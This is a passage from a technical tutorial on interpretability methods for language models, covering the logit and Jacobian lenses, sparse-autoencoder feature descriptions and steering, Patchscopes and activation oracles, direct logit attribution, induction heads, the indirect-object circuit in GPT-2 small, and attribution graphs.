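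In other cases, the correction adds almost nothing. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", followed by a row of dots before the answer. They applied the logit lens at the dots and compared only the scores of number tokens. When the model answered correctly, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. With a Jacobian lens, each number was easiest to read at the same layer and position as with the logit lens, and the accuracies were within 2 percentage points.

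*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for knowledge that Minerva-7B has but leaves out of its answers. The lenses disagreed mostly in the first third of the model. The paper notes that counting disagreements doesn't show which lens is right. In Sonnet 4.5, neither lens gave meaningful readings in the first third. According to the paper, the Jacobian lens is more useful for reading hidden states than for changing them, partly because removing a false idea made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases.

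The logit lens is therefore often sufficient for a quick look at the later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves call it very useful in practice. The Jacobian lens is more worthwhile when researchers are studying a concept that forms near the middle of the model or want a direction to swap or remove.

### What a list of lens tokens leaves open

The lens has one vector per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write appears only in fragments, such as "black" for "blackmail". The appendix of the original paper describes an extension that builds vectors for whole words from texts where the word comes next. Like the tuned lens, this extension sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

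Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the average, from concepts without a one-token name, or from content they fail to recognize. They also don't know why readings from the first third of the model are noisy. The early layers may not contain anything the model could put into words, or the average derivative over so many later layers may be too crude to show it. One experiment somewhat supports the idea that the early layers lack such content. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model's layers, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, but the change comes at about the depth where lens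 readings start to make sense.

The lists also leave out how concepts relate to each other, so someone who finds "dog", "chased" and "cat" in a reading can't tell which animal did the chasing. *A Bag of Concepts?* tested whether interventions on the lens directions could change which concept a model assigns to which role. It found no such effect, though the same methods detected effects that were present in control cases. In two of three models, the directions did influence the model's output about roles.

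## Naming a learned direction

Readers can compare a hidden state's token list with the text that produced the state, but a learned direction has no single source text. Some learned directions are the weight vectors of probes, which are classifiers that detect a property of a text from its hidden states. Others are the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of text. Directions of both types get a provisional name from the data used to find them. Sparse autoencoders find thousands of directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance, so those directions start unnamed.

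### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Zhang and colleagues explain that networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover the underlying directions. It takes a hidden state h from one layer, calculates an activation for each of its features, and rebuilds h from the few features that are active:

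aᵢ = σ(kᵢᵀh + bᵢ)

h ≈ c + Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here kᵢ is the feature's input vector, vᵢ is its output vector, the number bᵢ and the vector c are learned constants, and σ sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the vectors and constants to rebuild h accurately while keeping most activations at zero.

A feature has the same parts as an MLP neuron, so we can read its input vector through W_E and its output vector through W_U. But the autoencoder is not part of the language model, so the model never calculates aᵢ. The part of the hidden state that vᵢ describes may also be the combined output of several components.

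### Three ways to label a feature

Suppose an autoencoder for the toy model has a feature whose input and output vectors are both (1, 1), with b = −0.5.

| | cat | dog | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the token's embedding with the input vector | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Activation on a text ending in this token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of the output vector on the token's logit | −1 | −1 | 4 |

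The first two rows suggest the label "animals", while the last suggests "sat". Both labels are right, because the feature is active on animals and raises the logit of the verb that follows them. The input and output vectors are identical, so the labels differ only because W_E and W_U differ.

In the toy model, the first two rows have to agree because the hidden state is just the embedding. In a deep model, a product with W_E leaves out what the earlier layers have added. Researchers therefore usually run the model on a large collection of real texts, pick out the passages where the feature is most active, and have another language model describe what those passages have in common. This takes a lot of computing time, and a different collection of texts can lead to a different label.

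A probe or a difference of averages gives only one vector, so researchers have to decide how to interpret it. A probe's weight vector reads hidden states, as k does, but the model doesn't necessarily write anything along it. A difference of averages describes how hidden states differ, so it is more like v.

### When input and output labels disagree

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is most active on texts about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the texts and the promoted words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so a label based on only one of them would be incomplete.

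To see how common this is, they compared the two kinds of description for 100 features of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept than the texts did, and in another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The sample included only features whose descriptions had both passed an accuracy test, so these percentages may not hold for features in general.

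The layer also matters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's output vector promotes most through W_U. They then calculated two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens in real texts that appear on the list.
- The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model predict a token from the list. After the prompt "In my experience,", they raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation at that point. If r is the rank of the highest-ranked token from the list and p its probability, the score is the increase in (1 − r/V)p.

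In the first half of the model, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way around, and features in between scored low on both.

High input scores in early layers are surprising because the list comes from W_U, so it should show predicted tokens rather than the current one. They probably occur because Gemma 2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, so an output vector that resembles the embedding of "primary" also promotes "primary". Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, so the pattern may not hold in untied models.

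Such a label may not match a feature's effect on the model's output. The top tokens of one layer 8 feature were all spellings of "primary", and its input score was 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Strengthening it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary. Strengthening it further made the model repeat "school" over and over, apparently because the later layers treated the added vector as the word "primary" in the text and predicted what usually follows it. By contrast, a layer 22 feature with "hair" at the top of its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it led to fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

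Some features scored high on both measures, but even these often promoted a word that follows the label rather than the label itself. A feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses", and one with "have" at the top made it write "been". "Lenses" and "been" were further down the features' lists.

### Testing descriptions based on output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing a feature. The usual method uses the texts on which the feature is most active. The first alternative multiplies the feature's vector by W_U and takes the top and bottom 50 tokens. The second strengthens the feature while the model processes 32 random passages and records which logits change most. For each method, a language model turns the evidence into a short description.

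They tested the descriptions on about 12,000 autoencoder features and neurons from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 small, using one test for inputs and another for outputs:

1. For inputs, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first group activates the feature more strongly on average.
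2. For outputs, the researchers generate texts while strengthening the feature, and two more sets of texts while strengthening two random features. A language model has to pick the set that matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on active texts did better on the input test, while the two alternatives did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence did better than any single kind on both tests, except that a more elaborate method based on active texts did slightly better on the input test for the neurons of Llama 3.1 Instruct.

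Multiplying by W_U takes much less computation than searching a large collection of texts, and is sometimes nearly as accurate. For Gemma 2's residual stream features, descriptions that combined the two alternatives were only 3.5 points behind on the input test. But descriptions from W_U did worse on the output test in early layers, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this test is fairly noisy. The input test is lenient, because any difference in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass.

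Output descriptions can also help when no known text activates a feature. In some of Gemma 2's autoencoders, up to 29% of features never activated on the reference texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these "dead" features and tested each on about 1,600 prompts made from its output descriptions and token lists. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% in the MLPs. Most successes came from a single token after the start-of-text marker. Because there were so many attempts on such short and unusual inputs, this is weak evidence that the descriptions fit what the features do in ordinary text.

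#### Choosing features for steering

Researchers often want a label so that they can steer the model, which means strengthening a direction to bring a concept into the model's output. If the label describes only the feature's inputs, steering may fail, as it did with "primary".

Arad and colleagues tested whether their output score predicts which features will work. They generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how often the feature's listed tokens appeared. The tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, since the output score and the count use the same token list. But the score comes from one forward pass on one prompt, so the result shows that the effect carries over to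 other prompts.

The test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, depends less on the list. It rates whether a response includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions, and combines the three ratings into one score. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
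| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the original AxBench result. Compared with their own repetition of that experiment, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features don't work, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. The output score therefore helps reject bad features, but it doesn't provide a working feature for every concept.

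Using many features at once does not avoid the selection problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features for steering. Adding more of the top-ranked features did not consistently improve the results under any of the rankings, and beyond some number, features with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

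### Describing a direction with several tokens

A direction may not match any single token or feature. In that case, researchers can approximate it by a sum of token directions, as the Jacobian lens does for hidden states. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* does this for a direction in Qwen3-32B, computed as the model's average hidden state when it answers 50 questions as itself minus the average when it answers them in roles such as an alien or a soldier.

 

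The persona paper repeats the subtraction in 31 languages and reads each direction at layer 32. For English, the readings were:

| Method | Toward the assistant | Toward role-playing |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | "-pill", Dutch "maken" ("to make") | Chinese for "this industry", "to write" |
| Ranking by the Jacobian lens | "recommendations", "Activities", "assistance" | Chinese for "eternal", "forever", "tiny" |
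| Sum of Jacobian lens vectors | "recommendations", "):", a line break, "Activities" | None reported |

The logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any language. In the sums, the first token was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. In Chinese, it was the fragment "mitig".

These words fit an assistant, but someone who didn't know how the researchers had built the direction would be unlikely to guess "assistant persona" from "recommendations" and a closing bracket. The rankings also contain tokens with no obvious connection to role-playing, such as the German "Erotische", which appeared at the role-playing end in 28 languages. Some of these might be under-trained tokens.

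Directions can also share a first token even when they differ considerably. Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, yet the direction for Tamil, a language with few web pages, has the same first token as the English one. The model's behavior is better evidence for the name than the tokens are. When harmful requests asked the model to play an amoral character, moving its hidden states toward the assistant end of the direction reduced how often it gave harmful help from 51% to 23%.

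### Words made of several tokens

These lists contain only vocabulary entries, and many words and names have no entry of their own. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". If a feature stood for this word, its output list might include " n", because the model has to write that piece first, and its input list might include "astern", because that piece completes the word. The whole word would appear only in the texts that activate the feature.

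Models seem to assemble such words internally. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the columns of W_E. They used W_E because they were looking for the current word rather than the next one. At layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the closest column belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases.

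Words that always take several tokens have no column to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by replacing X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with the hidden state of the word's last token. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the full word. The model may not represent those words as units, or the prompt may not elicit them.

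Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the start of this process to the second layer of Llama 2 7B. They paired words the model assembles well with words it assembles badly, and copied activations from the well-assembled word to the other. When the pairs differed in their first piece, copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. When they differed in their last piece, doing so closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

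The way a word is split into tokens also affects the model's predictions. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after the single token "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word, "draft" or "diet".

Kaplan and colleagues believe that the MLPs retrieve whole words from a kind of internal dictionary. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because scaling the MLP's output up from zero improved the result gradually. But they scaled the output after the MLP had calculated it. A vector retrieved from a dictionary would also take effect gradually if one added it in increasing amounts, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

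#### Losing track of the pieces

As the model combines tokens into a word, information about the individual tokens fades. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbors from a hidden state. At the last token of words and names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the preceding ones. Other tokens showed no such drop. The information may still exist in a form that linear probes can't detect.

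Feucht and colleagues used this drop to search for the model's unwritten vocabulary. They gave a sequence a high score when probe accuracy dropped for the tokens inside it but not for those before it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It missed almost all the other multi-token words and names in the articles, and for Llama 3 only 5% of the sequences it found were words or names. A drop in probe accuracy therefore suggests that a direction may stand for a longer word, but it is not a reliable way to list such words.

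One remedy is to extend the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used existing tokens to fit rotations from hidden states to W_E and W_U, then used the rotations to create new columns and rows for multi-token words. They followed this with a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. The extended model predicted Wikipedia text almost as accurately as before (51.9% of tokens, compared with 52.2%). A token list could then include "northeastern", but only if that word had been added.

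### Descriptions in sentences

Kaplan and colleagues' prompt is an example of a more general method. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, have a language model put the content of a hidden state into words:

1. Run the model on the original text and save a hidden state.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. Run a model on the second prompt, and replace the hidden state at X with the saved one at a chosen layer.
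4. Let the model continue and read what it writes.

The second model can be the same as the first or a more capable one. If it is a more capable one, a learned map may have to convert between their hidden states. The logit lens is a special case that moves the hidden state to the last layer of the same model without changing the prompt.

Unlike a token list, the answer can name things that take several tokens and describe how they relate. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions from early layers were of Great Britain and then the Great Depression, and only those from later layers were of Alexander. None of these three names is a single token, so none has a row in W_U.

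The same approach can describe learned directions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention earlier work that used variants of it for features. But a direction has no natural length, so researchers must choose how strongly to insert it. A single direction may also be unlike any complete hidden state the model normally processes.

#### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Researchers can also train a model for the task instead of relying on a well-chosen prompt. In LatentQA, a language model learns to answer questions about activations given to it as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks and tested them on very different ones. Even narrowly trained models often generalized well, and adding more kinds of training data consistently improved them. In one example, another model had learned to play a game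 in which it gives hints about the word "tree" without using it. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word from that model's activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds problems with the standard training data, including the original LatentQA conversations. It proposes using better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text written by the model under study, and inserting the activations more strongly. According to the paper, larger gains will probably come from a better version of the task in which the oracle predicts the text before or after a set of activations.

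#### Where the description comes from

Multiplying by W_U is a fixed calculation, but a model that generates sentences from a hidden state can add information that the hidden state didn't contain. Suppose we insert a hidden state for France in place of X in "The capital of X is" and the model outputs "Paris". The hidden state may have contained only "France", with the later layers supplying the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method shows only that a model can get from the hidden state to the answer.

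Oracles have a related problem, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer the question from that text. In the guessing game, if the activations came from a conversation with hints about leaves and branches, an oracle could recover the hints and guess "tree" without finding the secret word in the activations. Giving the same text and question to an ordinary language model shows how much a reader could have guessed from the text alone.

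This comparison isn't possible for a learned direction, which has no surrounding text. Researchers can instead ask for a description of a random direction of the same length. A token list for a random direction usually looks like noise, but a language model may still write a fluent and plausible sentence about it.

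## Following a circuit from input tokens to output tokens

A single direction is only one part of a computation. A circuit is a set of components that, together with the connections between them, produces some behavior. For example, a circuit might include a head that copies a name and the earlier heads that direct its attention to that name. Everything that passes between these components in the residual stream is an unlabeled vector.

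Suppose a neuron adds the vector v to the residual stream and a later neuron has the input vector k. The strength of their connection is kᵀv. Elhage and colleagues call products of this kind virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between layers that may be far apart. But a strength of 0.8 doesn't show whether the two neurons handle names or numbers, and neither would knowing every virtual weight in the model. To find out, researchers extend the paths to the vocabulary, backward through W_E and forward through W_U.

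### Direct logit attribution

The shortest such path leads from one component straight to the logits. Since the final hidden state is a sum and W_U is linear, each component's output makes its own contribution to every logit. Direct logit attribution calculates these contributions:

1. Run the model on a text. At the last position, save the embedding, the output of every head and MLP, and the size σ that the final normalization divides by.
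2. Choose two tokens to compare, usually the correct next token and a plausible wrong one. Subtract the wrong token's folded row of W_U from the correct token's row, and call the result r.
3. For each saved vector u, calculate rᵀu / σ, with the same σ every time.
4. Add up the results. Apart from constant bias terms, the total must equal the difference between the two logits.

The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it measures how much more probable the model makes one token than the other. A component that raises both logits equally scores zero. If the two tokens are "Mary" and "John", the attribution shows what makes one name more probable than the other, but not what makes the model predict a name at all.

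In the toy model, suppose the current token is "cat", whose embedding is (1, 0), and a head adds (0.5, 1). The row for "sat" minus the row for "dog" is (2, 2) − (0, −1) = (2, 3).

| Part of the final hidden state | Vector | "sat" minus "dog" | After dividing by σ = 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.57 |
| Head output | (0.5, 1) | 4 | 3.14 |
| Sum | (1.5, 1) | 6 | 4.71 |

The head supplies two thirds of the preference for "sat", and dividing by σ doesn't change that share. But the share depends on which comparison we choose. For "sat" minus "cat", the head contributes 3.5 of the total 6.5 before normalization, so its share falls to 54%.

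Keeping σ fixed lets the components' contributions add up, but removing a component would also change σ. For the attention heads of a GPT-2 model, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that these attributions differed from the true direct effects by about 50% on average.

A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so we can divide its contribution further by source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits contributions by head and source token to compare the influence of two groups of input tokens on the next token.

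The method also works for vocabularies without words. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a Sudoku grid. Some heads specialize in one part of the grid, such as a row or a group of columns. A head that covers columns lowers a digit's logit for every cell in a column that already contains that digit, and raises it if the digit is missing. The paper checks these readings by replacing a head's output with its average. For a head that covers columns 4 to 6, this changed the relevant logits by 1.43 and those in a control comparison by −0.17.

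### Paths through two layers

Direct attribution shows what a head adds to the logits, but not where the head got it. In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, one can trace every contribution back to the input tokens. With the attention patterns fixed, the logits at position i contain the same terms as in a one-layer model: the direct path and the paths through a single head, which can now be in either layer. They also contain a new term for each path through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head:

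Σⱼ (A²A¹)ᵢⱼ (W_U W²_OV W¹_OV W_E) xⱼ

The superscripts are layer numbers, not powers. The product in the second pair of parentheses is again a table of token pairs. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs of heads virtual attention heads, because each pair has its own attention pattern and OV matrix. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 such paths. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 23 trillion paths even without its MLPs, too many to list.

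Elhage and colleagues measured how much the paths of each length matter without listing them. They first run the model normally and save its attention patterns, which they keep fixed in all later runs. In the second run, they save the heads' outputs but don't add them to the stream, so only the direct path remains. In the third, they add those saved outputs in place of the new ones, which includes the paths through exactly one head. Each further run uses the outputs saved in the previous one and so allows one more head per path. The change in loss between runs measures what the longer paths contribute. In their two-layer model, virtual attention heads, which are paths through two heads, made little difference, and the paths through single second-layer heads mattered most.

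#### Induction heads

Those second-layer heads are useful largely because they can have attention patterns that a one-layer model can't produce. A first-layer head can change what a later head uses as its query, key or value, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition creates virtual attention heads. K-composition produces induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, they raise the logit of "B".

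The mechanism needs two heads:

1. At "B", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds W_OV W_E x_A to the stream. The hidden state at "B" now records that "A" came before it.
2. At the second "A", the induction head forms its query from the embedding of "A".
3. The query matches the record of "A" in the key at "B", so the head attends to "B".
4. The head's OV circuit copies "B", which raises its logit.

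We can express the match in step 3 as a table of token pairs:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

Here W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. Each row corresponds to a current token, and each column to the token just before a possible source. For induction, the diagonal entries should be large.

In the toy model, let both W_QK and the previous-token head's W_OV be the identity matrix. The table is then W_Eᵀ W_E, and for the text "cat dog sat cat" this part of the score at the last position is:

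| Possible source | Token before it | Score from the last "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | none | 0 |
| dog | cat | 1 |
| sat | dog | 0 |
| cat | sat | −1 |

The highest score is at "dog", which followed "cat" the first time. If the induction head has the copying matrix −I from the earlier toy example, attending to "dog" raises the logit of "dog".

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token, even though random sequences lack the patterns of ordinary language. When the current token had not appeared before, they attended to the first position. The researchers also calculated the eigenvalues of the matching and copying tables, and the induction heads had strongly positive values for both. They had first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition,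 but a large product of two matrices need not have positive eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues are further evidence for the explanation.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which has MLPs, are part of a longer circuit. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit makes the model predict "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of them.

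To find the circuit, they work backward from the logits using a method they call path patching. They run the model on the original sentence, but along one chosen path they replace a head's output with its output on a sentence about three other people. If the logit difference falls, the path carried information about the names. In this method, a head's direct path to the logits may pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

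Only a few heads had large direct effects, including the three name movers, whose attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. The more a name mover attended to a name, the further its output pointed along that name's row of W_U, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that made the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and for the heads that those heads depended on.

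| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | A record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | The position of the first "John" |
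| S-inhibition heads | The last token | The second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
| Name movers | The last token | "Mary" | "Mary" |

We can label both ends of this circuit with tokens, but not all of the middle. When Wang and colleagues changed the recorded position of the first "John" in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they changed the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. No vocabulary entry stands for "the fourth word of this text", so a list of tokens would leave out most of what these heads pass on. The induction heads act as pointers here instead of copying the next token, so a head's usual function isn't enough to predict its role in a circuit.

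#### How complete the explanation is

The full circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences about unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads did about as well, so this test can't show whether a circuit is complete.

A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. The two gave similar results for most sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model must therefore have other ways to do the task.

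The circuit did help predict a mistake. Because the model detects which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave "John" a higher score than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### When later heads erase an earlier output

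Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component adds to the residual stream is still there at the end. But as Elhage and colleagues suspected, later components may delete it to free space. Space is scarce because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with d = 512. To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, they used the projection ratio:

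PR(a, b) = aᵀb / ‖b‖²

When b was the output of head 2 in layer 0, the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after that head and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to b and together removed a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output.

To show that these heads were responding to the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input to the heads' value vectors. The projection ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on reading the first head's output.

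The toy model shows how this misleads attribution. Suppose the head that adds (0.5, 1) comes early, and a later head reads its output and adds −0.9 times that vector, (−0.45, −0.9).

| Component | "sat" minus "dog", before normalization |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 |
| Early head | 4 |
| Erasing head | −3.6 |
| Total | 2.4 |

The sum is correct, but the table suggests two strong heads with opposite effects on "sat". Without the early head, the later head would have nothing to erase, so the total would fall only from 2.4 to 2. The early head's overall effect is therefore 0.4, a tenth of its attribution.

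In the four-layer model, the early head's attributions had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads across text samples. On average, the erasing heads canceled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two predictions.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit the problem. In "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and attribution assigns a significant share of the prediction to the early head. But when they replaced this head's input with unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose "bottom". The same replacement strongly affected four other heads with high attributions. This alone doesn't prove that the early head had no effect, because a constant addition can still raise a logit. The evidence that most of the addition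 disappears comes from the erasure measurements, which cover a single head in a small model. Janiak and colleagues do not claim to know how common such heads are.

A head's direct contribution to the logits can also understate its importance. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act mainly through the name movers' queries, so most of their effect on the logits is indirect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes another case, in which a head's output points toward the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. The head's direct score can be near zero even if the model depends on it.

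Direct attribution can also select too many components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared ways of finding circuits in transformers that produce mathematical formulas. Direct attribution consistently chose larger circuits than patching did, but the size of its circuits depended on a cutoff that the paper calls arbitrary.

#### Intervening instead

One remedy is to change a component's output and run the rest of the model again. If the component is the early head in the toy example, the erasing head's output changes too, which gives the correct effect of 0.4. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining attribution with such interventions. They also suggest testing many prompts with different correct answers, since a head that always favors "bottom" will be wrong about as often as it is right.

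Interventions can underestimate a component for a related reason. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over. Direct attribution on a normal run would attribute most of the logit difference to the name movers, while removing them suggests that they hardly matter. Both measurements are right, but direct attribution measures what the heads contributed in this run, while removal measures what the model would do without them.

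Part of the recovery may come from the heads that suppress copying. If no name mover raises the logit of "Mary", these heads have less to suppress. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines such responses in GPT-2 XL by comparing direct attributions before and after removing heads. It uses σ from the normal run for both and treats whatever the components don't account for as a separate term.

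Researchers can find backups by removing several heads together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by how much their importance grows once the name movers are removed. On new prompts, this ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave scores of about 0.4. The ranking worked even better with the normalization scales frozen, so a change of scale doesn't fully explain the backups' increased importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports similar behavior for directions instead of heads. After the paper suppressed a core group of directions, the output came to depend on others, some of which had previously pushed it the opposite way.

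### Attribution graphs

The other remedy is to include the indirect paths in the calculation, but in ordinary models many of these paths run through the nonlinear functions of MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has features that are mostly inactive, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

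To build an attribution graph for a prompt, the researchers:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and normalization scales.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the sum of the features' outputs plus a correction for whatever the features miss. The result matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
3. Connect the input embeddings, features and corrections to later features and to the output logits. The strength of a connection is the source's activation times the sum of all linear paths from its output vector to the target's input vector.
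4. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the logits. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes.

The corrections are called error nodes. They have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back.

The toy model's "animals" feature has input and output vectors (1, 1) and an activation of 0.5 on "cat". If it were a transcoder feature, the graph would have a connection of 1 from the embedding of "cat" to the feature, and one of 0.5 × 4 = 2 from the feature to the logit of "sat". A direct connection from "cat" to "sat" would add another 2. The path starts and ends with tokens, so only the feature in between needs a label from elsewhere.

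Because step 3 adds up all the paths through attention heads, it also accounts for erasure by later heads. If a feature had a direct path worth 4 and a path through an erasing head worth −3.6, the graph would show one connection of 0.4.

Ameisen and colleagues trace a circuit in an 18-layer model that completes the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote words with the right letter in the right place, and from there to the logit of "DAG". Suppressing the features for each word weakened the corresponding letter features, as expected from the graph. But this is a fairly coarse check, because the researchers grouped similar features by hand and chose the layers where suppression had the largest effect.

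#### The share left to error nodes

To measure how much of a graph is unexplained, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the connections, rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and multiply the strengths along every path. All influence on the output starts at either the input embeddings or error nodes, and the replacement score is the share that starts at the embeddings.

Errors build up along a path. Suppose 80% of a logit's input comes from features and 20% from error nodes, and each feature gets 75% of its own input from embeddings. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, even though at least 75% of the input at each step is explained. The completeness score measures each step separately, so here it would be between 0.75 and 0.8.

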